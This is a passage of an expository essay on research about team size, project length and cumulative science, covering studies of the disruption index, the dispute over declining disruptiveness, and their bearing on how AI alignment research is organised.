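# Team Size, Project Length and Cumulative Research: The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Alignment Research

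## How teams, projects and cumulative research are studied

The science of science is the quantitative study of how researchers choose problems, form teams, win funding, build careers and use one another's results. It draws on economics, sociology, network science and bibliometrics (the counting of publications and citations). Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Science of science* (2018), say its purpose is to find the conditions behind successful research, so that better tools and policies can speed up science. Part of the field examines how the organisation of research affects its results, including whether small or large teams produce more new ideas, whether long grants do better than short ones, and what happens to a line of work when its funding stops or its people leave.

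These questions matter in practice for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The field is young, and many of its projects involve a few people working for a few months. Such projects may let the field try many ideas with few resources, or they may produce results that nobody builds on. Most of the evidence that could help decide between these views comes from other fields, such as biomedicine and patenting, so it helps to know how researchers gathered it before asking how much of it applies to alignment.

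### Records and outcomes

Most studies begin with a publication database, such as Web of Science and Scopus, which are commercial, or OpenAlex, which is open. Each entry lists a paper's authors, their institutions, the date and the references, and researchers can use the references to build a network of which papers cite which. Patent offices keep similar records for inventions, and funders keep records of grants. Some databases link all three kinds of record. Dimensions, for example, covers about 7 million grants, 140 million publications and 160 million patents, with 1.7 billion citation links. It is one of the databases behind *Funding the Frontier* (2025), a project that traces the effects of science funding. University payroll records are harder to get, but they can show who worked on a grant and for how long, including technicians and students whose names never appear on a paper.

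A citation does not always mean that one piece of work built on another. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) used only the patent citations added by applicants, because those added by patent examiners tend to point to competing technologies. They had to invent an equivalent for software, so they counted one project on the code-sharing site GitHub as citing another when a core member copied the other project's code while working on the first.

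Researchers then choose an outcome. The simplest are the number of papers and the number of citations a paper receives within a citation window, a fixed number of years after publication. Others measure how unusual a paper's combination of sources is, whether later authors cite it instead of its predecessors, or whether its authors are still publishing years later. A few studies track results outside research. *Science as a Public Good* (2021) matched about 2.7 million papers to the US patents that cite them, and about 549,000 to news coverage.

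All these records depend on publication. Fortunato and colleagues point out that most scientific attempts fail, so publication data cover only the ideas that did well enough to reach print. This is a serious gap for the study of cumulative research, because a project that left nothing for others to build on may also have left no record. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, list 27 forces that drive the science system and judge that the standard data on publications, researchers and spending capture four of them. Coverage of published work is also uneven. The Web of Science data that Wu and colleagues used index journal articles, whereas computer scientists publish much of their important work at conferences.

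### Why one project may neglect the next

Research is cumulative when later projects use the results, methods or materials of earlier ones. For example, a biologist orders a cell line that another laboratory established, and a programmer starts from someone else's code. Economists have built this idea into models of growth, in which existing knowledge is an input to new knowledge.

Making a project easy to build on often benefits people other than those who did it. Let *c* be the value of the time and money a project spends making its work reusable, for example by documenting code or depositing samples. Let *b* be the benefit to the project and *B* the benefit to everyone who comes later. The project gains only if *b* > *c*, but research as a whole gains whenever *b* + *B* > *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *B*, the work is worth doing but the project has no reason of its own to do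 it.

Suppose that cleaning up a dataset takes three weeks, later saves its makers one week, and saves each of four other groups two weeks. The work saves nine weeks in total, but the makers lose two. Economists call the eight weeks saved by the other groups an externality, a benefit or harm to people outside the decision.

This argument does not show how large the shortfall is. Scientists share a great deal without being paid to, partly because citations and reputation return some of *B* to them, and funders or journals can require sharing. A simpler remedy is to keep a group on the same question. If the group expects to stay, it will be among the later users of its own work, so part of *B* becomes *b*. Project length and team stability therefore matter, because a group that expects to break up when the project ends lacks this incentive.

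Some evidence suggests that what suits a researcher differs from what suits the field, though it concerns the choice of problems. Fortunato and colleagues describe a model by Rzhetsky and colleagues of how biomedical scientists search for relationships between chemicals. Scientists crowd around a few well-connected chemicals, a strategy that works best for uncovering about the first 13% of the network of relationships but is inefficient for uncovering all of it. The model treats every experiment as equally hard and expensive, so the size of the inefficiency is doubtful. The inefficiency itself is plausible, because publishing safe papers steadily is good for a career, and the extra reward for a risky success does not make up for the chance of having nothing to publish.

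### The growth of teams

Over the past century researchers have moved from working alone to working in teams. Fortunato and colleagues cite an analysis of 19.9 million articles and 2.1 million patents that shows this shift in nearly every branch of science. In science and engineering the mean number of authors on a paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment explains only part of the increase, because mathematicians need little equipment and the share of their papers with more than one author still rose from 19% to 57% over the same period. In the social sciences that share rose from 17.5% to 51.5%, but in the arts and humanities single authors still wrote over 90% of papers at the end of the period.

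Teams have kept growing since. Fortunato and colleagues put the long-run growth rate at 17% a decade. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, estimated from a sample of about 48,000 articles in six fields that team size rose by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022, or roughly 30% a decade. The two figures come from different mixes of fields, so they are weak evidence that growth has sped up. In engineering, the average team grew from 2.34 authors in 2010–2014 to 4.00 in 2023–2025.

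Papers by teams also collect more citations. In science and engineering, they had 1.7 times as many as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000, and removing self-citations changes this only modestly. Part of the advantage may be publicity, since each extra author has colleagues who hear about the paper. Citation totals don't show what kind of work teams do. Wu and colleagues found that small teams more often produce work that displaces earlier work, but Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute this result largely to a flaw in the measure.

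### The burden of knowledge

The best-known explanation for the growth of teams comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009). Jones starts from the fact that nobody is born knowing anything. People must learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it, and each advance gives the next generation more to learn. Newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or learn a narrower area, which means they need colleagues who know the rest.

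Jones uses the microprocessor to illustrate the need for colleagues. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn their design into a working chip, and Federico Faggin did.

To test the idea on a larger scale Jones used US patents, with detailed inventor records from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors through a public website. Three trends over time fit the account:

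- The average patent had 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 at the end of the period, and the number rose in all 36 technological categories.
- Inventors' age at first patent went up by about 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch to another technological field between one patent and the next, which Jones reads as growing specialisation.

He then compared fields, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by the size of its citation tree, which consists of the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In fields with larger trees, teams were larger and inventors more specialised. Yet age at first patent was almost the same in deep and shallow fields, which one would not expect if deeper fields simply took longer to learn. Jones argues that people choose their field, moving towards those that pay better for the training required until incomes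 even out. At that point nobody will accept a much longer education in one field than in another, so people in deeper fields have to specialise instead.

Jones acknowledges that the inventors whose ages he could find were not a random sample. Other things also changed over the period, including the cost of working with somebody in another city and the customs about who counts as an author. But cheaper communication reached every field, and it doesn't obviously explain why teams should be larger in fields with larger citation trees, or why inventors should start later. The comparison between fields is therefore more persuasive than the trends over time.

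Newer data only partly support the account. Nee and colleagues found that papers became more narrowly focused between 2010 and 2022, as one would expect from a finer division of labour, but the researchers writing them had not obviously narrowed their range of topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the breadth of topics in established researchers' recent work was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014, and the margin of error includes no change. Twelve years is a short time to look for a trend that Jones describes as running across generations, but the result gives some reason to doubt that individuals keep getting narrower.

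Jones also argues that the burden of knowledge slows economic growth, because each innovator achieves less. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *against the burden of knowledge*, disputes the view that new ideas inherently get harder to find as there is more to learn. It notes that productivity could also lag behind research spending because ideas are getting harder to turn into products, or because scientific institutions waste the extra money. Either could be true whether or not the burden of knowledge explains the growth of teams.

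### Size, stability, length and continuity

Discussions of how to organise research often run together four properties that can vary independently.

**Team size** is the number of listed authors, inventors or core contributors on one output, not the size of their laboratory or company. A paper with three authors may come from a laboratory of forty.

**Team stability** is how much the same people keep working together across projects. Fortunato and colleagues distinguish small, stable core teams from the larger, changing groups that form around them, and attribute most of the growth in team size to those outer groups. They also report that small teams last longer when their core stays the same, while large teams last longer when members come and go, so stability may matter more for small teams.

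**Project length** is the planned time from start to finish. Publication databases are little help in measuring it because they record when a paper appeared but not when the work began. Grant records have start and end dates, but one project may span several grants, and one grant may fund several projects.

**Continuity of funding** is whether the money arrives without a break. If a laboratory's five-year grant is renewed eight months late, the laboratory has had a long project but also a funding gap, and it may have lost its technician during the gap.

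Two mathematicians can work together for thirty years on a series of short papers, while a consortium of two hundred people can assemble for one survey and disband within the year. Even if small teams produce more original work, we still couldn't conclude anything about three-month projects, because the small teams in the citation data may have worked together for a decade. In practice, though, the four properties tend to be correlated. Short grants make people leave, and big grants pay for big teams, so a study meant to measure the effect of one property can easily capture the effect of another.

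### Telling causes from coincidences

That last problem is an example of **confounding**, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Single authors and small teams write most review articles, while large experiments need many people. Researchers cite reviews and experiments differently, so a difference in citations between small and large teams could reflect the kind of work rather than the number of people. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they have measured.

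A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Fortunato and colleagues doubt there will be many, because experiments on scientists' careers with taxpayers' money would meet resistance. They expect researchers to rely instead on situations that happen to resemble experiments.

A **regression discontinuity** design compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. For example, if a funder scores applications and funds those above a certain line, applicants close to the line on either side should be much alike apart from the money, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the money. The design provides little evidence about applicants far from the line, and it fails if someone can raise the scores of favoured applications to get them over it.

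A **difference-in-differences** design compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose that scientists who lose a close collaborator go from ten papers to seven over some period, while similar scientists who lost nobody go from ten to nine. The first group fell by three and the second by one, so the estimated effect of the loss is two fewer papers. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the loss. Researchers can make this more believable by showing that the groups followed parallel trends beforehand, but they cannot prove it.

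A **case study** follows one laboratory, invention or project closely, through interviews, notebooks, correspondence or direct observation. It can show how something happened in a way that large datasets cannot. A patent on the microprocessor would list its inventors, but only a history of the work would show that the design might have stalled without Faggin. However, one case cannot show how common a pattern is, and writers tend to pick cases that make a good story.

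## Citation studies that found small teams more disruptive

Papers by teams collect more citations than papers by single authors, but citation counts don't show whether a paper opened a new direction or took an existing one further. For example, two well-known physics papers have similar counts. The first, from 1987, introduced a model of self-organised criticality, the idea that systems such as sandpiles drift by themselves towards a state in which a small disturbance can set off an avalanche. Most researchers who cite it do not cite the work it drew on. The second, from 1995, reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted in the 1920s. Researchers who cite it almost always cite Bose, Einstein or other predecessors too.

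In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) used these two papers to explain the disruption index, which measures whether a work disrupts or develops earlier work. They reported that small teams tend to produce disruptive work, which later authors cite instead of its predecessors, while large teams tend to produce developing work, which later authors cite along with its predecessors. The paper is the published version of their 2017 preprint, with more data and some different figures.

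### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) devised the index for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*. They reasoned that if an invention breaks with earlier technology, later inventors will cite it and stop citing what came before, but if it improves on earlier technology, they will cite both. Patents suited this purpose because applicants must cite relevant earlier inventions, and leaving one out can invalidate the patent.

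To score a paper or patent (the "focal" work), one takes all the later works that cite it, its references, or both, and counts three groups:

- N_F is the number that cite the focal work and none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the focal work and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal work.

The disruption index is then

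D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

The disruption score runs from −1, when every later work cites both the focal work and its references, to +1, when every later work cites the focal work but not its references. Suppose that 6 later papers cite only the focal paper, 4 cite it with its references, and 10 cite only its references. The score is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 10) = 2/20 = 0.1, which makes the paper slightly disruptive. The 10 papers that cite only its references pull the score towards zero, from the 0.2 it would be without them.

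Columbia University's patent on inserting foreign genes into animal cells, one of the founding inventions of biotechnology, scored near the top of the scale. Of the 339 later patents that had cited it by 2010, 338 cited none of its predecessors and one did. Another 14 patents cited only the predecessors, so the score was (338 − 1) / 353, or 0.95. A Monsanto patent on a soybean variety that resists the company's own weedkiller scored near the bottom, at −0.85, because all 150 patents that cited it also cited at least one of its predecessors.

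A work's score depends on how many years of citations are counted. The patent on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, scored 0.16 five years after it was granted and 0.37 by 2010, as more inventors cited it without citing its predecessors. The index also measures the direction of a work's effect but not its size, so a paper with five citations can score as high as one with five thousand. Critics have since found more serious faults in the index, some of which affect the comparison of small and large teams.

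### Results for papers, patents and software

Wu and colleagues collected 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects on GitHub. Their abstract gives the total as more than 65 million, slightly above the sum of these figures. The main comparison covered only 24.2 million articles, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects, because a work needs citations to get a score.

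The researchers first checked that the index agreed with other signs of originality. The 1987 criticality paper scored 0.86, in the top 1% of all papers, and the 1995 condensate paper scored −0.58, in the bottom 3%. The 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers they tested averaged 0.10, in the top 2%. Twenty scientists also nominated disruptive and developing papers from their own fields, and the index scores matched their nominations fairly well, though the researchers had first shown them the two physics papers as examples.

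In all three kinds of work, disruption fell as team size increased. Between teams of one and teams of fifty, the average disruption rank fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. The decline was already clear among teams of one to ten, which wrote 98% of the articles.

These are falls in rank, but Wu and colleagues described them in the preprint as drops "in disruption by 70%, 30% and 50%", which is easy to misread as a claim about the score itself. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can produce a large difference in rank. Review articles, for example, averaged −0.0009 and the papers they reviewed averaged 0.0008. On a scale from −1 to 1, that gap of less than 0.002 separates the 46th percentile from the 77th. The data support the claim that small teams rank higher on average, but they don't show that a typical small-team paper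 changes its field much more than a typical large-team paper.

Wu and colleagues found that 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers, a roughly sixfold difference. If team size made no difference, both figures would be 5%. (Their statement that solo papers are "72% more likely" to be highly disruptive compares 8.6% with this baseline, not with larger teams.) Large teams did better on citations. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely than the baseline to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, while single authors did about as well as teams of five. The link between small teams and disruption was also stronger among highly cited papers than among rarely cited ones, so it isn't due only to papers that hardly anyone read.

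For patents, Wu and colleagues counted only the citations that applicants added. They had a reason for leaving out the examiners' citations, but the direction of the result depends on that choice. In the preprint, they also tried the examiners' citations, for patents granted in 2009, and found that disruption rose with team size. Funk and Owen-Smith had found a very small positive correlation, 0.02, between the number of inventors and the index. Most of their patents dated from before 2002, when the records did not yet distinguish the two kinds of citation, which may explain the difference.

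### Older sources and slower recognition

Single authors and small teams cited older and less popular work, while large teams cited recent work that was already well known. Among single-author papers, 7.2% were in the 5% of papers with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of papers with ten authors.

Wu and colleagues also measured originality by how unusual the mix of journals in a paper's reference list was. Unusual combinations became slowly more common as teams grew to about ten people, then much rarer in larger teams. A group of eight specialists can connect more distant fields than one person can, even if its paper is less likely to displace earlier work. Whether small teams are "more innovative" therefore depends on the kind of innovation.

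Small teams' work took longer to be recognized. Wu and colleagues measured this with the Sleeping Beauty index, which is high for a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a burst of citations, and negative for one that is popular early and then fades. In the published paper, the average percentile on this index for teams of one or two was twice that of ten-person teams, while the preprint had put the ratio at four. Disruptive papers had fewer citations than developing papers after ten years, but more after thirty. They were also more likely to end up among the least-cited papers, at nearly every team size and over nearly every period. A funder that judges projects after three or five years would therefore tend to undervalue disruptive work, though many disruptive papers with few citations at that point would remain little cited.

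Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams eventually take up the ideas that small teams start. They followed 2,640 papers that had three or fewer authors, were highly cited and gained recognition slowly, and found that a growing share of the citations came from larger teams. This isn't good evidence of cumulative research across teams, because citations to almost any old paper would have come increasingly from large teams. The share of all papers with three or fewer authors fell from 91% to 37% between 1954 and 2014.

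### Comparing researchers with themselves

One explanation for these results is that different people join different teams. If original thinkers prefer to work alone, small teams will look more disruptive even if size has no effect. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same researcher.

The clearest figures are in the preprint, in which Wu and colleagues analyzed about 2 million papers by 88,863 scientists with Google Scholar profiles. Across all these papers, each additional team member was associated with a disruption score 0.00027 lower. They then compared each scientist's papers with one another by subtracting that scientist's average score and average team size. The decrease was then 0.00018 per additional team member, two-thirds of the original figure. When they also adjusted for topic, using the words in titles and abstracts, it was 0.00017, a little over 60% of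 the original.

For the published paper they repeated the exercise on a much larger sample of 38 million authors, whom an algorithm had identified from names, co-authors and references. They again found that most of the effect appeared within individual careers. When the algorithm's matches were checked against researchers' self-registered records, about a fifth were wrong. Still, the two samples were quite different and gave similar results, which is reassuring.

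The comparison makes it unlikely that the pattern only reflects who joins which team, but it can't rule out that the same person takes different projects to different teams. A physicist might write theory alone and run experiments with twenty colleagues. To test for this, Wu and colleagues divided 4,258 papers into those with figures and those without, assuming that empirical papers have more figures. Disruption fell with team size in both groups, and also when they examined review articles separately. These checks are useful but crude, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their adjustment for topic may miss detailed differences between one author's projects.

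Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute, who was not an author of the study, suggested a related possibility to The Conversation. A new idea begins with a few people, and if it survives early scrutiny, it attracts money and more researchers. Team size would then reflect the stage an idea has reached rather than cause the early work to be disruptive.

### Two exceptions

Disruption fell with team size in about 90% of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Both fields rely on conference proceedings, which the data leave out, so the scores for their journal articles miss many relevant citations. The pattern may be absent in computer science, or the data may be too incomplete to show it. In artificial intelligence, fewer than 1% of the articles in the data had more than six authors, so the data provide very little evidence about large AI teams.

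The GitHub results come closest to evidence about computing, and they show smaller teams scoring higher on disruption. However, 69% of the projects had the maximum score of 1, which leaves much less variation to explain than in papers. The projects also date only from 2011 to 2014, too short a period to show how later programmers used them.

The second exception is publicly funded research, where small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues looked at 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 whose authors acknowledged support from at least one of five large public funders, in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. On average, these papers ranked near the 31st percentile for disruption, well below papers in the same journals whose authors acknowledged no funding.

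The gap between funded and unfunded papers is hard to interpret. Web of Science began recording acknowledgements only in 2008, so the "unfunded" group probably includes many funded papers and leans towards earlier years, whose papers tend to score higher on the index. The comparison among funded papers avoids most of this problem and matters more for policy. If a small team were enough to produce disruptive work, funded small teams should have produced it too.

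Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons why grant-funded small teams were not more disruptive. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe proposals because they expect this, or a small team may lose its freedom to change direction once it has promised a funder particular results. The third would matter for short projects, because a group of three people on a six-month grant with fixed deliverables might have little of the flexibility usually associated with small teams. The citation data cannot show which of the three is right.

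### First uses of new concepts

All the results on disruption depend on one index, so a test that doesn't use it is valuable. In *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, Lin and Wu (2023) counted how many of 88 million papers from 1800 to 2020 and 6.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020 introduced something new. For papers, they used a large list of scientific concepts from Microsoft Academic Graph, a publication database, and credited a paper with a new concept if its title was the first to contain the concept's name. For patents, they looked for the first use of a code in the official classification of technologies.

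Papers with two authors were more likely to introduce a concept than papers with one, but the chance fell steadily as teams grew beyond two. Patents by larger teams were also less likely to introduce a new code. Lin and Wu conclude that small teams have an advantage in producing new ideas. This agrees with the 2019 study, except that the earlier study ranked single authors above pairs.

The relationship is extremely weak, however. The correlation between team size and introducing something new was −0.002 for papers and −0.03 for patents, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. With samples this large, almost any correlation is statistically significant. Correlations tend to be small when an event is rare, and only about one paper in 213 introduced a concept, but rarity alone doesn't explain a correlation as small as the one for papers. If half of all papers came from small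 teams with a 0.6% chance of introducing a concept, and half from large teams with a 0.3% chance, the correlation would be about −0.02, roughly ten times what Lin and Wu found for papers.

Some of the small correlation Lin and Wu found, and perhaps all of it, could also come from the growth of teams over time, since they describe no adjustment for year. A paper from 1900 was likely to have one author, and it also had a better chance of being the first to use a term that is now standard. The same problem affects patents, because the data start in 1976 and any code already in use then counts as new the first time it appears. The test is also not fully independent of the earlier work, because Lingfei Wu was the lead author of the 2019 study. It offers only a little support for the original finding.

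### Flat and hierarchical teams

*Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 self-reports of what individual authors had done on their papers to study how teams share leadership. The reports fell into two broad roles, leadership (directing the research and presenting it) and support (collecting data, analysing it and discussing it). A team's "lead ratio" is the share of its members in leading roles. The ratio is 0.125 for a team of eight in which a senior scientist chooses the question and writes the paper while the others collect and analyse data, and 0.75 if six of the eight help to direct the research.

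Xu and colleagues then used the self-reports to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers whose authors had not described their roles. Hierarchical teams (those with a low ratio) produced less novel work than flat teams and more often developed existing ideas. Hierarchical teams also raised the productivity of the people at the top, which may help explain why such teams are common.

The lead ratio tends to fall as a team grows. A single author has a ratio of 1, and a team of ten with one leader has a ratio of 0.1. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore be an effect of hierarchy, and a large team might recover some originality by giving more members a say in the direction of the work. The evidence is correlational, and the roles are estimates for most of the 16.4 million papers. But the finding suggests that the number of names on a paper is a poor guide to how a team works.

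### The authors' case for both kinds of team

Wu and colleagues conclude that research needs small teams to open new directions and large teams to solve known problems and refine what already works. Work that develops existing ideas can be science of the highest quality. The 1995 condensate experiment won a Nobel Prize, and so did the detection of gravitational waves, which more than 1,000 authors reported. Evans told The Conversation that the gravitational-wave experiment, which no small team could have done, might be "the most conservative experiment in history", since it tested Einstein's century-old hypothesis. Jason Owen-Smith, one of the inventors of the disruption index, also told The Scientist that science needs both small and large teams.

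Wu and colleagues are concerned about the balance between small and large teams because funders have been moving towards larger ones. In *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, a University of Chicago press release on the study, Evans advises funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, expecting most to fail. The paper is more cautious. Since the small teams with public funding were no more disruptive than the large ones, Wu and colleagues warn that sponsoring small groups directly may not be enough to preserve their benefits.

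## Whether the disruption index measures disruption

A database can supply the three counts behind the disruption index for millions of papers. Anyone who treats the result as a measure of disruption assumes that the database lists each paper's references correctly, that citation habits are similar across the papers being compared, and that authors leave out older references because a newer paper has replaced them. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

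### Papers with no recorded references

If a database lists no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are both zero, because both count later works that cite the paper's references. The score is then N_F / N_F, which equals 1, the maximum, even if the paper has been cited only once.

Some papers and patents have no references, but others appear to have none because the database has lost them. These errors are more common among older publications, so they can produce a downward trend by themselves. Suppose that papers with references average 0.01 in every decade and papers recorded without references score 1. If better records alone reduce the share without references from 20% to 2%, the overall average falls 86%, from 0.208 to about 0.030.

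### Long reference lists

The paper in the earlier example scores 0.1 because 6 later papers cite only it, 4 cite it with its references and 10 cite only its references. If it had also cited one popular paper, which 80 further papers cite, its score would be (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 90), or 0.02. If two of the six papers also cited the popular one, they would move from N_F to N_B, and the score would be (4 − 6) / 100, or −0.02, so the extra reference would change the paper's rating from slightly disruptive to slightly developing.

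Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, rearrange the formula to show why scores tend to shrink over time:

D = [(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B)] / [1 + N_R / (N_F + N_B)]

The top lies between −1 and 1, but the bottom has no upper limit. With the popular reference included, and before any of the six papers cite it, the top is 0.2 and the bottom is 1 + 90/10, or 10. N_R grows with the number of papers published and the number of references in each. N_F + N_B grows only with the number of papers, because a later paper can cite the focal paper only once. As reference lists get longer, N_R/(N_F + N_B) rises, which makes the bottom larger and pushes the score towards zero.

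In the data that Petersen and colleagues used, the average number of references per paper rose from 9 in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. Longer reference lists and the growing number of papers together double the total number of citations about every 14 years. This growth is called citation inflation. In a sample of 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, papers with 50 references had disruption scores about 0.06 lower than papers with 5, after adjustment for year, citations and number of authors.

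Whether this counts as a bias depends partly on why reference lists grew. If authors cite more because search engines make papers easier to find, a falling score doesn't measure a change in innovation. If they cite more because new work draws on more earlier work, part of the fall may be real. A regression can't separate the two explanations, so adjusting for list length would remove that part too.

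Petersen and colleagues therefore also built artificial citation networks, in which the "papers" have no content and so cannot be innovative. When reference lists stayed the same length, the distribution of scores was stable, but when the lists grew, scores converged towards zero. In some versions, the researchers also raised the chance that a paper citing an earlier one would cite that earlier paper's references too. Authors who cite their own work tend to do this, and it adds to N_B. The simulations show that changes in citation habits are enough to produce a decline, but not how much of the decline in real data they explain.

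*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, adds a comparison between two formats of one journal. From 2011 to 2015, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published ordinary research articles alongside longer, online-only articles called PNAS Plus. Petersen and colleagues consider the two formats nearly indistinguishable except that PNAS Plus articles are longer and have longer reference lists, and they report that the comparison supports a causal link between longer lists and lower disruption scores. This is better evidence than a comparison across decades, since the journal and period are the same. It is weaker than an experiment, because nobody assigned articles to the two formats at random, and a study that needs more pages may also be a different kind of study.

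### The citation window

The score also depends on when one stops counting citations, as the PageRank patent showed. Suppose the 6, 4 and 10 citing works in the earlier example appeared within five years of the paper. Over the next ten years, another 20 works cite the paper but not its references, 2 cite both and 8 cite only the references. The paper's score rises from 0.1 to (26 − 6) / 50, or 0.4.

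Researchers usually count citations over the same window for every paper, often five years, so that older papers don't have longer to collect them. But work that takes decades to win recognition will have few citations after five years, and one or two of them can change its score a lot. A fixed window also doesn't remove citation inflation. Petersen and colleagues point out that a shorter window reduces N_R and N_F + N_B in similar proportions, so their ratio stays about the same.

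### The dispute over declining disruption

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) used the index to study about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Average scores fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, according to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), an account of the dispute for the Research on Research Institute. The finding soon reached newspapers and US congressional hearings.

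Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing references. They found that a bug in the plotting software had dropped all works with a score of 1 from the 2023 paper's charts of the distribution of scores, but that the averages still included these 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

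They then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each work's date and its numbers of references and citations. The average score fell almost exactly as it had in the real data, even though random citations carry no information about which ideas replaced which.

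Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defended their finding in a preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They concede the plotting error but say that it affected only two panels of one figure and none of their calculations. They also ran a version of their critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works without references. The predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They compare the drop for papers to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel Prize-winning one (0.131).

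That comparison makes the decline sound larger than it would be for a typical paper. Park and colleagues report that 4.3% of the papers in their Web of Science data score exactly 1, and those papers alone add 0.043 to the average. The entire average is 0.040, so if both figures describe the same papers, the rest average roughly zero. Park and colleagues also found a decline using precomputed scores that exclude works without references. But they measured that decline as a fall of 15.5 percentile points, and percentile ranks can magnify small differences in score, as they did for team size.

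Their objection to the shuffling test is stronger. Shuffling leaves N_R roughly unchanged, so anything N_R contributes to the trend will appear in both the real and the shuffled networks. When they used a version of the index without N_R, the score still fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. But Petersen and colleagues had already argued that citation inflation could explain the decline in this version too.

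Much of the argument is about databases. Park and colleagues could not share their data under the Web of Science licence, so Holst and colleagues relied partly on SciSciNet, an open alternative. In SciSciNet, 23.1% of works score 1, more than five times the share in Web of Science. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had correctly recorded the references of 45. The 2023 study had excluded the other three, so the check provides little evidence about errors in Park and colleagues' own data. But the decline for papers also nearly vanished when the critics removed works scoring 1 from Web of Science figures, so the problem isn't confined to SciSciNet. That test was crude, because it also removed papers that had references and correctly scored 1.

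Park and colleagues say they included works without references on purpose. Several founding patents in biotechnology cite no earlier patent. One of them, on a genetically engineered bacterium, led to the US Supreme Court case *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*. Removing all works without references would discard some real breakthroughs. But a patent that cites no patents may still depend heavily on published science, and these examples cannot justify keeping records whose references are missing from the data.

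*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's title is milder than the preprint's, saying only that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. But in a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, Vincent Ginis says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He adds that this makes the 2023 result an unreliable basis for a conclusion, but doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

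According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the reply shows that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research. The sample includes editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books, most of which would have no references. This is a serious fault because these items exaggerate the effect the critics set out to measure. The critics told The Economist that they had since reconstructed Park and colleagues' use of Web of Science and that their critique held. Russell Funk said they had done the reconstruction improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right, which Curry and Waltman see as a reason to use open data in such studies.

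The patent data are also missing many citations near the beginning and end of the period that Park and colleagues studied, according to a re-analysis by Macher and colleagues (2024) that Petersen and colleagues describe. After adding the missing citations, Macher and colleagues found that disruption had risen in several technology areas central to computing and information. Petersen and colleagues' own analysis of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 shows a slight rise in disruption after 2005, but they judge the whole trend too small to matter. Their analysis can't test the steep fall reported for earlier decades.

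*Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) notes that the dispute was still not fully resolved by October 2026. INSEAD counts more than 100 independent studies that found declining disruptiveness, some without using citation data. But studies that use the same index on similar records may repeat the same errors. The evidence that papers have become much less disruptive is weak, because missing references can explain much of the fall and longer reference lists might explain the rest. The evidence for patents is somewhat better, because part of the decline remained even in the critics' preprint, but the missing patent citations make that result doubtful too. Comparisons between papers of the same year, field and type are safer than comparisons across decades, provided the papers also have similar numbers of references.

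### Variants and tests against expert judgement

Researchers have proposed many variants of the index. The simplest leaves N_R out of the formula, which gives the example paper a score of 0.2 whether or not 80 outside papers cite its popular reference. But if two of the papers citing it also cite that reference, the score falls to −0.2. Petersen and colleagues also object that this variant classes the vast majority of papers as disruptive.

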